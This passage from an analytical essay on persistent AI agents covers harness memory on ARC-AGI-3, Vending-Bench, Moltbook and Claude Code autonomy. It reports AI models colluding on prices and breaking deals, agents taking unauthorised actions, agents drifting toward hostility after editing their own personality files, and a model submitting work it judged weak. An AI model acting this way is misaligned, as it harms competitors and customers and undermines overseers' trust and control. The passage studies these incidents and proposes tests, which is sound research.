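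Both harnesses therefore give the model some memory during a game. The comparison varies how much of it survives within a single long run, and does not test the other three kinds of persistence (memory across sessions, self-started action and changes to the weights).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
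| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows. At equal effort, the gap is 36 points at the maximum setting and 80 points at the low one. With the adapter, effort hardly matters. The gap is probably smaller at maximum effort because a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again before every move, and more effort per move partly makes up for that loss. The bottom row doesn't quite fit this explanation, since Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little.

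In the 167 cases where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Across all the runs, it was about 3.7 times as fast.

The gap can't be attributed to persistence alone, partly because OpenAI's models are trained with their past reasoning available, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains. The Standard harness removes that reasoning, which they have learned to rely on, so it may lower their scores more than it would lower those of a model trained to work from notes.

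The adapter also changes two settings at once, the same two that OpenAI had changed in July on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gives only the combined score, so we don't know which setting mattered more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that people can compare models fairly.

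Better memory seems to have helped the stronger model more. It closed 29% of the gap between Sol's score and 100%, and 96% of the gap for Astra at maximum effort. The two models played different sets of games, so this is only a hint that persistence helps better models more.

Comparisons between models can hide a change of harness. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by date, gives GPT-5.6 7.78% in July and GPT-6 99.95% in September. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6's score came from the Standard harness and GPT-6's from the adapter. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 still scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6, a larger gain than the adapter added at maximum effort. Someone who saw only the two listed scores could credit the whole rise to the model, while someone who also knew about the adapter could credit too much of it to memory.

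### What else a harness changes

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products give their models longer time horizons than METR's default harnesses do. It found almost no difference on METR's own tasks. One of the default harnesses, ReAct, is the basic agent loop with almost nothing added. In the other, Triframe, several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. Claude Code can start helper agents, and both commercial products prompt the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

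METR recalculated the horizons many times on random resamples of its data. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, and the model's horizon barely changed.

This comparison also concerns long single runs, but every harness in it already let the agent see what it had done so far. METR changed how the agent organised its work, while ARC Prize changed how much of its earlier thinking the agent kept. The second change could matter far more, because the chance of forgetting something grows with the number of rules an agent needs, just as the chance of an error grows with the number of steps in a run. An agent that needs six rules at once and has an 80% chance of remembering each will have all six 26% of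 the time. At 99%, it will have all six 94% of the time. Better memory therefore adds little to a harness that already rarely loses anything.

More structure can even hinder a model. In one of METR's runs, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, noticed at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects the model tends to avoid unticking items on a list. A persistent agent that stores its plans would carry that habit into later work.

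*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise found that coding harnesses running the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points in the share of tasks they solved, but by up to 40 times in tokens used per solved task. All but the largest of the differences in success could have been due to chance. An always-on agent makes far more calls than a person would request, so a fortyfold difference in token use could determine whether anyone runs it.

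On ARC-AGI-3, though, some harnesses raised scores by much more than memory did. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use the program to plan its moves. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with OpenAI's 38.3%. The result is self-reported, and it is somewhat flattering because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. But the reruns are unlikely to explain a 57-point gap, so most of the gain presumably came from the method, which a model could follow in a single session.

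Memory achieves much less when combined with a weak method or model. In May 2026, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, the program whose arrival the UN University's computing centre called a rupture, to play the public games. OpenClaw had memory and could run code, and it scored 5.2%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

### Notes from earlier games

Testing memory across sessions requires a different setup, in which an agent starts new work with or without notes from earlier work. Agno, which sells agent software, ran such a test in August 2026. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) describes how an agent running GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the 25 public games and wrote manuals that another agent could learn from.

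The other agent ran Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model. Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade* reports that it scored 37.33 without the manuals and 96.42 with them. The manuals also reduced its output from 195,000 tokens per game to 65,000. The model's weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from the manuals.

However, the manuals seem to cover the same games that Gemini then played, so they are more like a walkthrough than like experience in a job, where next month's contracts differ from this month's. A fairer test would base the manuals on half of the games and have Gemini play the other half. The result also doesn't depend on the agent having a past of its own. The manuals came from play that wasn't Gemini's own, and anyone could have pasted them into a single request. The difference came from what the manuals contained, and persistence is one way to get them written.

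The test does suggest when it is worth letting an AI system compute between requests. Suppose that a system spends $c$ tokens preparing while nobody is asking it anything, and that each later request then takes $s$ fewer tokens. The preparation pays for itself after

$$q = \frac{c}{s}$$

requests. The manuals saved Gemini about 130,000 tokens a game. If writing them had taken a million tokens per game (an invented figure), they would have paid off after eight plays of each one. The contract agent could similarly spend a quiet night listing every renewal date and notice period, so that the next day's questions need only a glance at the list.

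This kind of work is a mild form of self-started action, and a Dot that researches its user's apps while it has no assignment already does something like it. It saves money only if the system guesses roughly what people will ask. It reduces waiting time even when it costs more overall, because most of the computation happens while nobody is waiting. It could also improve accuracy when each request has a fixed budget, since the model can use the whole budget on the question itself. But a patient user could get the same result from a request-response system by asking for the list first and the answer second, so the gain is in speed and price, which are matters of degree.

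### A year of running a business

The games on ARC-AGI-3 are short compared with the months people want agents to run. Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent runs the business for a simulated year over a context of many millions of tokens. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, who may be adversarial. The score is an average over five runs.

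An agent needs both a long single run and some form of memory to do well here, because so much text would not fit in a context window. But we can't tell from a high score alone how much either contributed, since every model gets the full year. A direct comparison would have the same model run the same business through 365 separate requests, each containing only that day's accounts and emails. If it earned nearly as much that way, the year-long history would add little.

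In recent results, the agents' behavior is more interesting than their earnings. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a competitive version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, which can't be compared with scores from the solo version. After the models learned that they would compete on a busy San Francisco street, they began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

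Price-fixing is a good candidate for behaviour that short, separate runs would not show, because economists have a standard reason to expect it only among sellers who will meet again. Suppose each of two sellers earns $a$ a day while both keep to the agreed price. A seller who undercuts the other earns $b$ that day, and then both earn only $w$ a day in the price war that follows. If $\delta$ is the chance that they will still be competing the next day, keeping the agreement pays when

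$$\delta \ge \frac{b-a}{b-w}$$

With $a = \$10$, $b = \$15$ and $w = \$5$, the critical value is 0.5. A sensible seller cheats immediately below that value, but honouring the agreement is worth more above it, even though neither seller has become any cleverer. A longer future does create a kind of threshold here, at least in what is most profitable for an agent to do.

It is unclear whether the models respond to that incentive. Sol quickly broke its own agreement, even though most of a year of competition may have remained. Language models' training data also includes a lot about cartels, so they might propose a minimum price even in a one-day competition. Andon Labs could test this by telling the models beforehand that the competition will last a day, a week or a year, and comparing how often they agree on prices and how long they keep to those agreements.

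### Agents without a task

Self-started action is the hardest kind of persistence to test, since any instruction to begin comes close to being a request. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone*, Szeider (2025) gave agents about as little instruction as possible, telling them that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each agent ran in a loop, ending every cycle with a private note that became the start of the next. It could also save things in a database and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly. Szeider ran six models three times each, with ten cycles per run.

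Seven of the agents invented projects. One, running OpenAI's o3, studied how ants find routes and proposed a "negative pheromone" to warn other ants off a bad path. Over later cycles it turned the idea into an algorithm, analysed a small version mathematically and wrote a program to test it. It had no way to run the program, so in the last cycle it went through the code step by step and found four bugs.

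Four other agents ran experiments on themselves. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes. It then decided to predict only the general type of action. The remaining seven agents wrote philosophy about their own nature.

What an agent did depended heavily on its model. GPT-5 and o3 each produced projects in all three runs, Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy in all three, and Grok 4 did something different each time.

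Szeider doesn't read any of this as self-awareness. He thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and biases in how they work. The instructions are another reason for caution, because they included the words "You exist in cycles" and described the agents' memories, so it isn't surprising that many agents wrote about both. The operator also encouraged some of them, for instance by telling the Gemini agent that the purpose was to see what emerges when an agent is free to explore.

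All 18 agents had the loop and the database, so the study compares models, not degrees of persistence. Szeider writes that the project builders set themselves tasks immediately, and that the philosophers turned to their own nature as soon as they started. The agents' memory was empty at that point, so the inclinations were already in the models, and persistence gave the agents time to pursue them.

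### An experiment with more than two doses

So far, giving the same model more persistence has mostly made it succeed more often, at lower cost and on longer tasks. These are differences of degree, even when they are very large. The price-fixing comes closest to a difference in kind, but nobody has yet shown that it depends on the length of the competition.

Nearly all of these comparisons have only two conditions, which is the main weakness of this evidence. Astra's two scores, for instance, are only endpoints. To tell a steep slope from a jump, researchers need a dose-response experiment like those in pharmacology, which give different groups different amounts of a drug and plot the effect against the dose.

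The dose here could be how long an agent's memory lasts. Researchers would put one model in charge of a simulated business for a year, with the same tools and token budget in every run. Some agents would keep nothing from one day to the next, while others would keep their notes for 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or all 365 days. A second series would keep memory fixed and vary how long the business runs, and a third would vary how much the agent may start without being asked. Changing all three together would repeat the problem with the adapter.

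Some agents should also get notes of the same length from an unrelated business. If those notes helped as well, the benefit would come from something other than the agent's history, such as general advice in the notes. Others should get notes from another agent's year in the same business, to show whether it matters that the history is the agent's own.

If profits rose gradually with the length of memory, the gain would be incremental. If they stayed flat up to 10 days and were much higher at 30, researchers would have to test 12, 15, 20 and 25 days to tell whether the rise was a jump or a slope. If it was a jump, the whole rise would fall between two neighbouring lengths, however close together they were, instead of being spread across several.

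Researchers should also look at individual runs, because an average can hide a jump, as it could with the small models that either learned a skill or didn't. If half the businesses were thriving at 15 days and half had gone bankrupt, the average would fall between the two outcomes, even though no single business was there.

This takes many more runs than Vending-Bench uses. If a business survives with probability $p$, the standard error of the survival rate measured over $n$ runs is

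$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.5$, the standard error is 22 percentage points for five runs and 5 points for a hundred. Five runs per dose could therefore make a smooth curve look jagged or hide a real jump. A hundred runs at each of seven doses would take 700 simulated years, which would be expensive with a leading model but practical with a cheap one.

The task also has to leave room for improvement. ARC-AGI-3 no longer does for the best systems, because by November 2026 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored between 97% and 100%. Besides measuring how much money the agent makes, researchers should choose in advance which behaviours to count, such as agreeing on prices or acting on a false note. They should repeat the experiment with an older and a newer model. If a critical length of memory appeared only in the newer one, that would support the view that persistence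 produces a phase change once the model is good enough, a view that AutoGPT's failure did not rule out.

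## What deployed persistent agents have done

Some deployed agents have run for months among real people and other agents, longer than any of the experiments described so far. Their record is a natural place to look for any behaviour that persistence produces and single requests don't. It also shows whether people have given agents more freedom in steps or gradually. But these deployments aren't controlled experiments, and owners can change the model, the notes or the instructions at any time.

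### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw began in November 2025 as a WhatsApp relay that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger built over a weekend. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) traces how it grew into an assistant that answers through more than a dozen messaging services. It stores its memory in local files, so it can use in one service what it learned in another. A file called SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, and the harness gives this file to whichever model the owner has chosen.

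On 28 January 2026, Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a Reddit-style site where agents were supposed to post and people only to read. He said his own OpenClaw agent had built it. The site's instructions told agents to visit about every four hours. On each visit the agent read recent posts, and the model's output determined whether it posted, commented or did nothing. Moltbook had a very large number of agents with memory across sessions and a limited ability to start actions on their own.

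Within days, agents were posting about their own consciousness, publishing manifestos against humanity and discussing a secret language. They also had a religion, Crustafarianism, based on crustaceans and shedding shells. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", and Clark described it as an agent ecology.

Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned them all, and that nothing stopped one agent from registering hundreds of thousands of accounts. Journalists at 404 Media found that people could also post directly under any agent's name. A post on the site was therefore no proof that an agent had written it, let alone unprompted.

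### Who started the religion?

An agent that wakes on a timer should post at regular intervals, whereas a person may prompt one to post at any time. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used this difference to judge which agents acted autonomously. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. This ratio, called the coefficient of variation, is zero when the gaps are all equal. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as influenced by people.

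Of the 9,838 agents that posted at least five times in the first two weeks, 15% were classified as autonomous, 55% as human-influenced and 30% as in between. The remaining agents, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

Li then traced six topics that had attracted attention to their first posts, none of which came from an agent in the autonomous group. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all started with irregular posters. Crustafarianism's founding post announced, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain", which Li takes for human humour. The first anti-human manifesto came from an agent in the middle group. Agents wrote about "my human" because the site's instructions suggested sharing something they had helped their human with. Li reached no conclusion about the secret language.

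Li acknowledges that agents might also post irregularly for reasons unrelated to human prompting, such as how much of interest the site offers at different times. Even chance could have this effect. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts on a share $q$ of its visits, at random. The coefficient of variation of its gaps is then

$$\sqrt{1-q}$$

which is below 0.5 only if $q$ is above 75%. An agent that nobody ever prompts, but that posts on half its visits, scores 0.71 and lands in the middle group. The autonomous group contains only agents that post nearly every time they wake.

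An outage may have distorted the results much more. A security breach took Moltbook offline from 31 January to 3 February. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. If an agent had posted exactly every four hours for two weeks except during the outage, that gap would raise its score to about 1.6, and Li would class the agent as human-influenced. Li doesn't mention excluding the outage when describing the calculation. In shorter periods that don't include the outage, the autonomous share is much higher, at 48% for 3 to 6 February and 39% for 7 to 10 February.

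Li treats the outage mainly as a test of the method. When the site came back, owners had to log their agents in again, and 88% of agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Li concludes that human-influenced agents returned first, but elsewhere attributes the high autonomous share after the restart to timer-driven agents returning first. Either way, the order of return mostly reflects how quickly owners noticed that their agents were logged out.

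In the paper's first version, 26.5% of the classified agents were autonomous, and irregular timing was associated with other signs of human involvement, such as promotional posts. The revision five days later covers more days and measures timing differently, and that association no longer appears.

We can't conclude from these figures that people wrote most of Moltbook. But calling Crustafarianism a religion that agents founded by themselves would require showing that nobody prompted the founding post, and the evidence suggests that somebody did.

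Even if a person started Crustafarianism, it could still have spread from agent to agent, and that spread would be more relevant to persistence than its origin. Its share of posts fell from 0.51% before the outage to 0.18% after it, which looks more like dying out than taking over. Li reads the fall as a sign that people had been keeping the topic alive, but "my human", which came from the site's instructions, fell even further. Li also infers that these topics didn't spread through conversation, because about 91% of the material on them was in new posts, not replies. But an agent that read about Crustafarianism and then wrote its own post would produce the same pattern.

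### Did lasting communities form?

Conversations on Moltbook were short from the start. In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) found that most comments in the first week never received a direct reply, and that the replies that did come usually arrived within seconds. Li found that when one agent commented on another's posts, the second agent commented on the first's posts in about 1% of cases, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks.

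Eziz also looked for a four-hour rhythm in the site's overall activity and found no clear one. Individual agents could still have been regular, because thousands of timers that start at different moments would add up to steady traffic. The regularity that Li's method relies on therefore still needs a direct check on agents whose settings are known.

A week may be too short for communities to form. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compares Moltbook's first six months with the six months in 2008 after Reddit first let users create their own communities.

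| | Moltbook, January–July 2026 | Reddit, January–July 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that posted or commented | 183,565 | 121,999 |
| Share of those accounts that ever commented | 25% | 41% |
| Comments per commenting account | 390 | 62 |
| Similarity in topic of communities that share members | 0.43 (0.35 by chance) | 0.61 (0.34 by chance) |

The last row shows whether accounts tend to join communities on related subjects, with 1 meaning identical content. This tendency is clear on Reddit and much weaker on Moltbook. Moltbook's communities also drifted further from the subjects in their names over the months, while Reddit's stayed about as close to theirs as before. Moltbook had more cases of one account commenting on two others that never responded.

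Most of Moltbook's agents didn't stay long. Tens of thousands were active for less than two weeks, and only hundreds for three months or more. Reddit's users were spread far more evenly between short and long stays. Presumably many owners lost interest in running their agents.

Some researchers blame the site's design for the weak social structure. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) counts the participants in each thread as a group. It finds that 97% of Moltbook's groups have three or more members, but they overlap less than groups in any other network it examined. It attributes this to how agents meet on the site rather than to their capabilities. Li's data fit this explanation, since 86% of first contacts came from an agent finding a new post with few votes, and agents who keep being shown strangers have little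 chance to use what they remember about one another.

The agents may also have been hard to influence. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked to, and that no agent stayed influential for long. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) attributes an agent's behaviour mostly to its SOUL.md file. If every visit begins with the same description of the agent, a few remembered conversations may not change its behaviour much.

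These findings complicate the argument that populations of persistent agents will behave in new ways. That argument assumes that the agents last and meet repeatedly, and most of Moltbook's agents did neither, so the site doesn't refute it. It does show that giving a very large number of agents a memory, a timer and a place to meet isn't enough. The few hundred agents that stayed for months would be a better test. Researchers could check whether these agents returned to the same partners more often than newcomers did, and whether they did so more the longer they stayed.

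### How long Claude Code works without stopping

Moltbook can't show how people's trust in agents has changed over time, because most owners soon left. The coding agent Claude Code has a steadier record of use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed Claude Code's "turns", which run from a user's message until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has barely changed, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Only one turn in a thousand lasts that long, so the increase reflects the most ambitious uses.

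Anthropic describes the rise in turn length as smooth across model releases. It argues that each release should have produced a jump if turn length depended only on what models could do. Other things were evidently changing too, such as users' trust in the agent, the tasks they chose and the software around the model. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in.

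Karpathy's impression that coding agents suddenly became useful around December could still be right, even though the smooth rise seems to count against it. An agent that gets the same 30-minute job right twice as often is far more useful but doesn't take longer turns, and a better model may even finish sooner. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

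After mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter. Anthropic thinks one reason may be that the number of users doubled by mid-February. If the new users made as many turns as the old ones but never long ones, the top 0.2% of turns among old users would become the top 0.1% overall, and the 99.9th percentile would fall even though nobody had changed how they work. An influx of new users could also hide a jump in turn length. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reads Anthropic's chart as showing a rebound when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, which would link at least one rise to a new model.

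People seem to have gradually given this agent more autonomy, though four and a half months of data from one product isn't enough to be sure. Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people give them, so use could still jump if many people relaxed their checks at about the same time.

These figures describe long single runs, since a person starts every turn. Anthropic also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and had Claude rate each action for autonomy and risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Some of the most autonomous actions were routine checks triggered by a heartbeat, which scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Watching an inbox for urgent business messages scored 7.5 and 1.7. Much of what these agents do on their own initiative, then, is monitoring.

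### A research assistant over 115 days

*Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) gives the most detailed account of one persistent agent at work. Alzahrani, a physician and public health researcher, ran an OpenClaw agent from 31 January to 25 May 2026 and used it for papers, teaching, software and administration. The agent had scheduled jobs, access to his files and 17 folders for specialised helper agents. By the end it had 502 memory-related files and 57 files of reusable instructions.

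The agent's records list 482 completed pieces of work, about five for each day it was active. They also list 889 failures, checks, corrections and new safety rules, nearly two for each completed piece. Some of these, such as citation checks, are good signs rather than mistakes, but together they show how much supervision the work involved.

The logs contain 8,059 messages from Alzahrani, the agent's user, or 84 per active day and 17 per completed piece of work. The agent ran for almost four months, but it was far from working alone. Alzahrani found no sign that it needed less input from him overall as its memory grew, but he did give it more kinds of work. He calls this an expansion of capacity and doesn't claim that the agent saved labour.

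Alzahrani's study comes close to testing the accumulation argument that a persistent agent gets better the longer it runs. If that is right, similar work should have needed fewer messages and corrections in May than in February. Alzahrani proposes this as a hypothesis for later studies, but his totals can't test it because the mix of work changed.

The study's main weakness is that Alzahrani designed the system, used it, analysed it and stood to benefit from it. He had no control group and no record of how much he had produced before using it. He counted completed work by searching the agent's own memory files, and didn't systematically count the projects he abandoned. A short script and a journal manuscript each count as one piece. He reports all of this. The case shows that one motivated expert could keep such an agent useful for months, but not that he did more than he would have with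 an ordinary chatbot.

Evidence from deployed agents has something in common with open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent a long, messy job in a realistic setting and study in detail what happened, instead of scoring it on hundreds of short tasks. These evaluations can show what very long runs achieve because they can include jobs that are too expensive to repeat many times. The multi-day cosmology project that Osmani describes is informative in this way. Its results could be compared with those of an established program, so it is much better evidence than the 11,000 lines of code that another agent produced in a long run.

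But one success is weak evidence of reliability. By the usual statistical standard, an agent that succeeds in its only attempt could still have a true success rate as low as 5%. People also publish successes more readily than failures. Very long runs have therefore shown what agents can sometimes do, but not how often they fail, which a company needs to know before delegating such jobs.

### Do unauthorised actions require persistence?

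In 2026, several AI developers reported that long-running agents had taken actions nobody had authorised, and paused some of their work on such agents. A capable model with tools can also exceed its instructions during a single short assignment, without any memory of earlier ones, so these incidents don't by themselves show the new behaviour that the phase-change view predicts.

Longer runs give an agent more opportunities to take unauthorised actions. If each step carries an independent 0.1% chance of one, at least one happens in 1% of ten-step runs and 63% of thousand-step runs. However, a hundred separate ten-step runs carry the same 63% risk in total. In this simple model, the risk depends on the total number of steps, so a company would not reduce it by splitting one long run into many short ones.

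Agents are taking more actions in total, so even rare kinds add up. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent would take about eight irreversible actions per thousand. Most would be what its owner wanted, but any unwanted ones would be hard to undo.

Persistence would matter in its own right if the risk *per step* rose during a run or carried over from one run to the next. The most suggestive cases so far involve agents that can edit their own SOUL.md file. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* cites documented cases in which such agents' personalities drifted and they became hostile. Each edit affects everything the agent does afterward, including its next edit, so small changes could build on one another.

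A few cases don't show how common this is, or whether the owners' edits contributed. Developers could test the effect of persistence in a simulated workplace by giving two groups of agents the same model, tools, permissions and number of steps. One group would keep its notes and personality file from run to run, while the other would start each run from the original files. If both groups overstepped equally often, persistence would only have added opportunities to overstep. If the first group overstepped more and more often as its files changed, the extra risk would come from what the agents had carried over.
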